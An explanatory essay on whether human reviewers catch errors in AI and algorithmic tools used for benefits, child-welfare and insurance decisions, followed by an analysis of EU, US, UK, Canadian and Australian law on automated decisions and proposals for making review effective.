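Agencies and companies often respond to concerns about an AI system's mistakes by saying that a person reviews its output, and many laws require such a review. Experiments with benefit adjudicators, social workers, bank staff and military cadets have tested whether reviewers catch the mistakes.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues ran an unusually careful test of Colorado's tool, which drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and their employers. They took 200 past claims from workers who had quit and gave each one to four of eight adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Six members of the state's quality team then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them,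 and chose the better one to send. They made 1,598 comparisons.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it cut the average drafting time by only four seconds, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8), and the quality team did not prefer the assisted drafts. The tool sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones adjudicators spent the time saved on editing. The average questionnaire for claimants also grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions.

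An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey, or on a comparison with its own past work, would probably have bought this tool. In 90 comparisons, the quality team preferred the model's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent 31% of the time. The p-value was 0.1, so a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if there were no real difference. Magesh and colleagues therefore overstate this result when they write that the model "significantly outperformed" the old questionnaires.

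The old questionnaires were also a low bar. Adjudicators working without AI in the trial beat them by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, since the agency chose them partly for their interest and availability.
- They had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put the relevant facts on one screen.
- They may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, which researchers call a Hawthorne effect.

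If the second reason is right, the tool might help more during a surge in claims, as Magesh and colleagues expect, because a model's drafts don't get worse when the staff are rushed. But rushed staff may also edit less, and the quality team strongly preferred drafts edited by an adjudicator over the model's raw output.

Colorado could test these explanations with little extra work. Its quality team could review questionnaires it already has from the eight adjudicators, written before the trial. If the team found these no better than their colleagues' questionnaires, expertise would not explain the result. Giving some adjudicators a realistic daily quota would show the effect of time pressure.

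The most hopeful result is that the tool may reduce differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often suggested topics they might have missed. The quality team rated their unaided drafts clearly below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. If that holds up, a claimant's result would depend less on who gets her file. But this is weak evidence about how other adjudicators would respond, because it comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by the two adjudicators' opinions of the tool.

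The models were also small and are now old. The researchers adapted an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 because claimants' data could not leave the state's secure computers. Current models would probably write better questions. The trial's other main limitation is that it tested questionnaires, not decisions. Nobody measured whether better questions led to faster rulings or fewer appeals.

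Adjudicators sent the model's draft question unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it 1% of the time, which Magesh and colleagues take as a sign that they neither trusted it blindly nor ignored it. That interpretation is reasonable for this task, but the researchers did not plant bad drafts to test whether adjudicators would notice them. A wrong recommendation to deny would also be more serious than a poor question, because the claimant could lose her benefit rather than a few minutes.

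### Do reviewers notice wrong advice?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study how workers responded to real errors in a statistical score. Workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most families. For a time, the software misread some of the families' past records as zeros, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

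The software marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They still investigated only 66% of the reports marked this way, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had understated and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the understated reports and 15% of the others, so the hotline workers had probably noticed real danger.

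These workers had two advantages. They could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned the job before the score existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills it requires. If so, colleagues who have always worked with the score may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial of a similar score in another child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers could consult the score for some families but not for others. Children in the families whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than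 the score would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

An experiment for the European Commission had a much less encouraging result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whichever AI made them. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that presented the results, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

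In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of participants from the general public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid, compared with 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. The 9.0% is 143 of all 1,592 public participants, including those who received correct advice, so it understates how often people followed incorrect advice when they received it. If a third of the advice had been incorrect, for example, the public would have followed 27% of the incorrect advice.

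Other experiments suggest that people follow advice they already agree with. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers tested a mock crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Relying on intuition this way would help officers with good intuition catch the system's errors, but it would also let prejudiced officers keep their prejudices even if the system were fair.

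A series of Dutch experiments on evaluating teachers found something similar. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with the other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They were, however, more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Civil servants who took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal were also no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, but they did not show this ethnic pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them alert to it. The experiments found no automation bias only in the sense that an algorithm's bad advice was no more persuasive than a person's. Reviewers who trust both too readily could still wrongly deny a claimant benefits.

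### Why the results conflict

Differences in the information reviewers had explain much of the conflict. A hotline worker in Allegheny County could open a family's record and see that the score had left something out. A bank employee who gets a discriminatory recommendation usually has nothing comparable to check it against. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 20% of creditworthy local applicants and 30% of creditworthy foreign ones. A third of the wrong rejections of foreign applicants are due to the bias, but no single file shows which ones. Reviewers who check one case at a time can catch a missing document, but they have to compare many cases to find discrimination.

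The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with help from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. An adjudicator faces the same kind of extra work if accepting a denial takes one click but overturning it requires writing a page.

Expertise explains less of the difference in results. The bankers and recruiters in the European experiment were professionals, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. The cadets did better than the public, but they differ from it in many ways besides training.

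None of these experiments varied information, effort and expertise together, so their relative importance is uncertain. The setting may also matter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk scores, finds that the scores have at most a very modest effect and finds no evidence of over-reliance. But judges are independent and used to defending their decisions, so they are in a better position to resist bad advice than an adjudicator with a daily quota. Even if judges mostly ignore the scores, that doesn't show that reviewers can tell good scores from bad ones.

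### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies can make matters worse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. This protects the public only if those people can recognize and correct bad outputs.
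3. The evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably, and that they also override good outputs.
4. Oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's basic flaws in place.
5. The promise of oversight still makes the algorithm seem safe, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

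The third premise is too strong if it means that oversight never works. The child-welfare studies are good counterexamples, and Grimon and Mills measured children's injuries, not just disagreements with the score. But Green is right that the freedom to override can do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An article in The Parliament Magazine acknowledges that oversight can work, but reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after practice and an explanation of the algorithm. It therefore recommends that regulators require tests of oversight.

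The fourth premise is the most convincing. An adjudicator who notices that the software misapplies the rule on medical resignations can correct the claims she reviews, but the error will continue in other claims. Human review fixes the error for everyone only if someone collects the overrides, spots the pattern and corrects the software.

The fifth claim is harder to prove. Sweden's Försäkringskassan defended its biased model by saying that a human investigator made the final decision, and UnitedHealth gives a similar answer about its physicians. These examples show that organizations use reviewers as a defense, but not that they would have given up the software if nobody had accepted that defense. They might have automated more, as Michigan did with MiDAS, and lost the chance for staff to spot false accusations.

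Green's argument therefore gives good reason not to accept a promise of review as proof of safety, but little reason to remove reviewers. The distinction matters because keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

### Designs that could make review real

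**Judging before seeing the advice** has the best direct evidence. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that, in experiments published in 2021, people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it. They also liked and trusted these designs less than the ones that let them rely on the AI. The Colorado adjudicators were likewise enthusiastic about a tool with no average benefit, so popularity is a poor basis for choosing a design. Judging first takes extra time, which an agency could limit by requiring it only when the AI recommends denial.

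**Planted test cases** can show whether people who review AI recommendations are paying attention, as they can for quality reviewers. If reviewers catch 80% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The agency would have to block any letters generated by the test cases. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, but there seems to be no published trial with people who review benefit or insurance claims.

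**A minimum review time** would rule out the 1.2-second reviews alleged at Cigna. There is evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on software, and the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's point that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. But this doesn't show that a minimum time helps. A reviewer can leave a file open for five minutes while reading her email, and some of the Colorado questionnaires properly took less than two minutes. Lower quotas would probably be more useful, because they give reviewers more time without making them spend it on easy claims.

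**Independent second review** has the same weakness as using one model to check another, because a persuasive recommendation can mislead both reviewers. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. The closest real test is the quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which did not reduce appeals or reversals. But the attorneys who did the reviews read the judges' drafts, so their review was not independent.

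Requiring reviewers to record their reasons can improve or worsen their decisions, depending on who must give them. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites older experiments in which people who felt accountable examined decisions more thoroughly and showed less automation bias. But if only disagreement requires a written reason, agreeing is easier. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a tool that recommends whether people are eligible for benefits, a participant from a civil-society group raised the possibility that caseworkers have to justify each departure from the recommendation to quality staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends also asking for reasons for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements. A short reason that cites a specific document would be harder to fake than a standard phrase. The experiments concern accountability in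 general, and requiring reasons for both agreement and disagreement still needs to be tested.

Reviewers need **authority to overrule** the software, and a job description alone doesn't provide it. Allegheny County's workers had real authority. They dropped a third of the reports labeled mandatory, even though each one required a supervisor's approval. A care coordinator who risks discipline for missing a target based on the software's predictions has much less authority. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that autonomy contributed to their result, but they could not vary it. An agency could test its effect by requiring a supervisor's approval in some offices and not in others.

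### What a low override rate can mean

Agencies and vendors may point to a low override rate as evidence that their software is accurate, while critics may cite the same number as evidence of rubber-stamping. It can't settle the matter for either side. In this hypothetical example, three agencies each review 10,000 recommendations and overrule 200 of them, or 2%:

| Agency | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overruled | Correct ones overruled | Wrong decisions at the end |
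|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 200 | 190 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 1,500 | 190 | 10 | 1,320 |
| Good software, poor reviewers | 200 | 20 | 180 | 360 |

The second agency makes 66 times as many wrong decisions as the first. At the third, the reviewers increase the number of wrong decisions, which would have been 200 without them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Measuring this requires an independent check of a random sample of recommendations, because the override rate doesn't show which ones were wrong.

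The override rate also depends on which cases reviewers see, a point *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes about oversight in general. If the first agency sent its reviewers only the 1,000 most doubtful recommendations, including 150 of the 200 wrong ones, the same careful people using the same software would overrule about 14% of what they read. The other 50 errors would take effect without review.

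## What laws and courts require

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit, a statistical score marks him as fit for desk work, and the agency refuses his claim. He may want to know whether software was involved, why he was refused and whether a person read his file. He will also want someone to reconsider the refusal, and money to live on until they do. European law helps him most with those first three questions, but mainly if no person made a real decision. American law gives him a hearing whether a person or software refused him, but no general right to learn about the software.

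### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Because a disability claim contains health data, the organization must also have either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest.

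The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever a score implies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

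Otherwise, nobody could have given the woman a full explanation, because only the lender would have counted as the decision-maker, and it generally did not have the information that SCHUFA held.

If an outside company scores the warehouse worker and the agency refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the SCHUFA ruling should help him. His position is less clear if the agency calculates the score itself, because the judges relied partly on the fact that one organization produced the score and another made the decision. They also set no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. Officials who refuse 95% of low scorers may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and usually reaching the same result.

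Under the ruling, a national law can still authorize automated refusals. But that law must require measures to minimize errors and prevent discrimination, and it must let the worker reach a person, give his side and challenge the result.

### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit too weak. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the resulting judgment, sets out what the customer could demand. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

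A company that wants to withhold information from a customer as a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

For the warehouse worker, a useful explanation might be that his score was low because his file had no specialist's report from the past year, and that a report confirming his limits would have raised the score above the cut-off. He could then get the report, or argue that the benefit rules don't require one. A standard like this might have exposed Robodebt early, because to explain the procedure honestly, the department would have had to say that it divided a year's income by 26.

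The requirement is harder to meet with a language model because the reasons it generates may not be what produced its answer. Rerunning the claim with one fact changed would give the worker a more reliable explanation.

### What the July 2026 amendment postponed

The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because parts of it also cover decisions that people make with help from AI. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The list therefore covers a private life or health insurer that uses AI to set premiums, but it may not cover one that uses AI only to refuse claims.

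The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, postponed most duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, by moving the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. It did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

| AI Act provision | What it would do for the worker | Start date |
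|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Make developers design the system so that people can oversee it | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Tell him that the agency used a high-risk system | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 27 | Make the agency assess the effects on people's rights before first use | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 86 | Give him an explanation of the AI's role in the decision | August 2, 2026 |

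*Article 86* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so an official's signature would not remove the right. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

But the worker may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so an agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems in service before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption refers to the whole Act except its prohibitions, so it appears to include Article 86. Public authorities must eventually make even unchanged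 systems comply, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the delay is limited to Chapter III. That is correct about the start dates, but the exemption for existing systems could still leave Article 86 with little to apply to. A court would have to settle this, and until then the GDPR is the safer option for the worker.

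Article 22 could change too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it away from its current form, a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026). A later draft by member states dropped that change, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports. Negotiations were continuing in late July 2026.

### The American balance of interests

In the United States, the Constitution bars the government from taking away a person's property, which includes benefits already granted, without due process. The Supreme Court explained how much process is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a review of his file and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

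- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could cut off Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court thought that disability decisions rested mainly on medical reports, which officials could judge on paper, and that Eldridge could get a full hearing and back pay later. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare had nothing else to live on.

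Reversal rates in *Mathews* ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed decisions, depending on what was counted. The Court concluded that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well.

A numerical example shows how automation affects the balance, though it isn't a strict calculation. Suppose a wrongful termination costs a recipient $4,000, and an earlier hearing would cut the risk of one by five percentage points. The hearing is worth $200 to the average recipient, so the balance weighs against it if it costs $600. Suppose also that the agency uses one formula for 4,000 people, and that an independent test of the formula would cost $100,000 and reduce the risk by the same five points. The test is also worth $200 per person but costs only $25 per person. A court that rejects hearings as too expensive could therefore still require the agency to test its formula.

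Idaho used a statistical formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The formula's developers had discarded most of their original data because of errors and gaps. Some people's budgets fell sharply without a usable explanation, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that the formula was too unreliable and the notices too poor to satisfy due process.

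In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses' judgment about how many hours of home care people received. Litigation revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people. But the state courts ruled against the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of the rule that introduced it. That remedy is weaker than Idaho's, since a state can readopt a bad formula after giving proper notice.

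The worker in the example is a new applicant, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether new applicants have the same constitutional protection as people already receiving benefits. Federal statutes give applicants much of the same protection. The table compares his position under EU law and at the US Social Security Administration.

| What he wants | EU benefit agency | US Social Security |
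|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was used | Yes, if the decision was fully automated; more widely from December 2027 | No general right |
| Reasons | How the software used his data, if the decision was fully automated | Written reasons for the refusal, but not necessarily the software's role |
| A human decision | On request, if the decision was fully automated | Yes, at a hearing before a judge |
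| An appeal | Yes, under national procedures | Yes, usually within 60 days at each stage |
| Payment meanwhile | Depends on national law | No, because he was never paid |

If he were already receiving benefits and the agency found that his back had improved, he could keep them during the first stages of his appeal. He would normally have to request this within ten days of the notice, and he might have to repay the money if he lost. Congress added that protection in the 1980s, after the Supreme Court had declined to require it in *Mathews*.

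Continued payment for care can matter more than any other right. Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the pending case against UnitedHealth, appealed when the company stopped covering her nursing stay, and it rejected the appeal a day later. According to the complaint, as recounted in Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials*, she went home because nobody would pay for her to stay, then fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. A ruling in her favor can't undo that injury.

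### Individual circumstances and "sole basis"

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. A physician or other suitable professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending nursing care.

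These rules are sensible but hard to enforce. Ziegler explains that neither Congress nor the health department has ever given "medical necessity" a binding definition, partly because good care differs from patient to patient. An insurer can therefore put a physician's name on a denial and say that the physician considered everything. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues point out in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) that the federal standards don't require insurers to have a process for ensuring compliance.

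State laws differ in how much of a role they allow software in denying care. Under Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary. California's stricter SB 1120, in force since 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part. A licensed professional must make the decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

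Suppose software recommends denying a nursing stay and writes a summary that leaves out the therapist's warning about falls. A physician reads the summary for one minute, checks the patient's age, and signs the denial. Under a "sole basis" rule, the insurer can argue that the physician's judgment was a second basis. She probably violated California's rule, since she never considered the patient's history, but proving it would require a record of what she opened and for how long.

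Article 22's word "solely" raises the same problem. The White House's 2025 rules for federal agencies' own AI use the wording "principal basis", which covers more cases but is just as hard to prove. A better rule would regulate what the reviewer sees. Mello and colleagues recommend that a professional assess complex requests without an AI-made summary or a recommendation to deny. This would take insurers more time, but an inspector could check compliance by looking at the reviewer's screen.

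Even California's SB 1120 leaves triage mostly unregulated, including software that only helps set review dates. As a state law, it also does not govern Medicare Advantage plans or employers that fund their own health plans.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since February 2026, organizations have generally been free to make significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". This test is better than "solely" by itself because merely signing off on the software's decision doesn't count as involvement. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation.

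The relaxation helps a disability agency less, because stricter conditions still apply to health data. The agency would need the worker's explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. A housing office would have more freedom if it refused a claim without using health or other sensitive data.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it isn't limited to decisions made "solely" by automation. Before launching a system, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, and at the two highest, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also give notice, explain the decision and tell people how to challenge it. The government updated the directive in June 2025 and gave departments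 until June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the new requirements.

If the worker applied for Canada's federal disability pension, he would get some protection even if the software only advised an official. But the directive is an internal government policy, which is harder to enforce in court than a statute, and it doesn't bind the provinces. Departments also assess their own systems, so an official who underestimates the harm of a wrong refusal can assign a system too low a level.

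Australia has moved more slowly, despite Robodebt. Its social security law has long treated decisions made by a computer program as an official's. The government accepted the royal commission's call for reform and in November 2024 began consulting on a general legal framework for automated decisions. From December 10, 2026, a narrower change will require organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially contributes to. The worker could learn from such a policy that the agency uses software, but not whether it affected his claim or why he lost.

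### Correcting one decision or all of them

All these rights depend on someone using them. Ziegler cites a 2023 survey in which 35% of people on Medicare were unsure whether they could appeal a denial and another 7% believed they could not. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5% of refusals were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, if a faulty formula wrongly refused 10,000 people, appeals would correct about 930 refusals and leave about 9,070 in place. Better notices might double the number of appeals, but more than 8,000 wrongful refusals would still stand.

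A class action can cover people who don't bring their own cases. It works best against a fixed rule or formula, because the same fault affects everyone and a court can examine it once. If a language model misreads different facts in different files, the insurer or agency will argue that each case needs its own trial. Class actions are also slow, as they were in Michigan and Australia.

A duty to reopen similar cases would be quicker. Under its current rules, the Social Security Administration may reopen a disability insurance decision within a year for any reason, and within four years for good cause, such as an obvious error in reading the evidence. But a change in how it interprets the law is not good cause by itself. If the worker proved that the agency had misread the rule on back injuries, the agency could still leave in place its refusals of others with the same injury. A better rule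 would require any agency that loses a case over a rule or formula it applies to many claims to search its database for everyone affected. The search might take a day, although deciding the cases again would take much longer.

Published denial data and pre-launch assessments can reveal problems before anyone sues. An unusually high denial rate can show a regulator where to look, but it doesn't identify the patients an insurer wronged. An assessment can catch a formula that conflicts with the law, but the assessors may not foresee that staff will stop reading the files. An agency needs both, and it also needs to review a random sample of decisions after launch.

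### Did any of this change outcomes?

The clearest evidence comes from *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), a case that predates modern AI. The Supreme Court struck down a Social Security rule that gave a child disability benefits only if her condition matched or equaled one on a medical list, while adults who failed that test got an individual assessment. The settlement that followed made the agency reconsider claims it had refused since 1980, and more than 100,000 children won benefits. Few of them could have won through their own appeals, because the time limits had passed.

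National figures did not improve after the Medicare Advantage rules took effect in 2024. Insurers denied 6.4% of prior authorization requests in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. They overturned about the same share of appealed denials in both years, 81.7% in 2023 and 80.7% in 2024. Without a comparison group, these figures do not prove that the rules failed. Doctors may have sent weaker requests, or denials might have risen even more without the rules.

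The lower denial rate reported for nursing care in 2024 is not evidence that the rules worked. naviHealth's denial rate for nursing admissions was 14% in June 2024, while the Senate investigation put UnitedHealthcare's rate for post-acute care at 22.7% in 2022. But the Senate's figure covers several kinds of care and only UnitedHealthcare's own plans.

Sweden's welfare agency withdrew its biased model to check it against the EU's AI Act, even though the relevant duties did not yet apply. The withdrawal spared some parents needless investigations, but nobody has measured whether the agency's current checks are fairer.

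No one appears to have published a study of whether the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings reduced wrongful refusals, or whether SB 1120 reduced wrongful denials in California. The effect of SB 1120 would be fairly easy to study because many insurers also process claims for self-funded employer plans, which the law doesn't cover. Researchers could compare how denials changed in covered and self-funded plans after the law took effect in January 2025, and have doctors re-examine a random sample of denials from each group.
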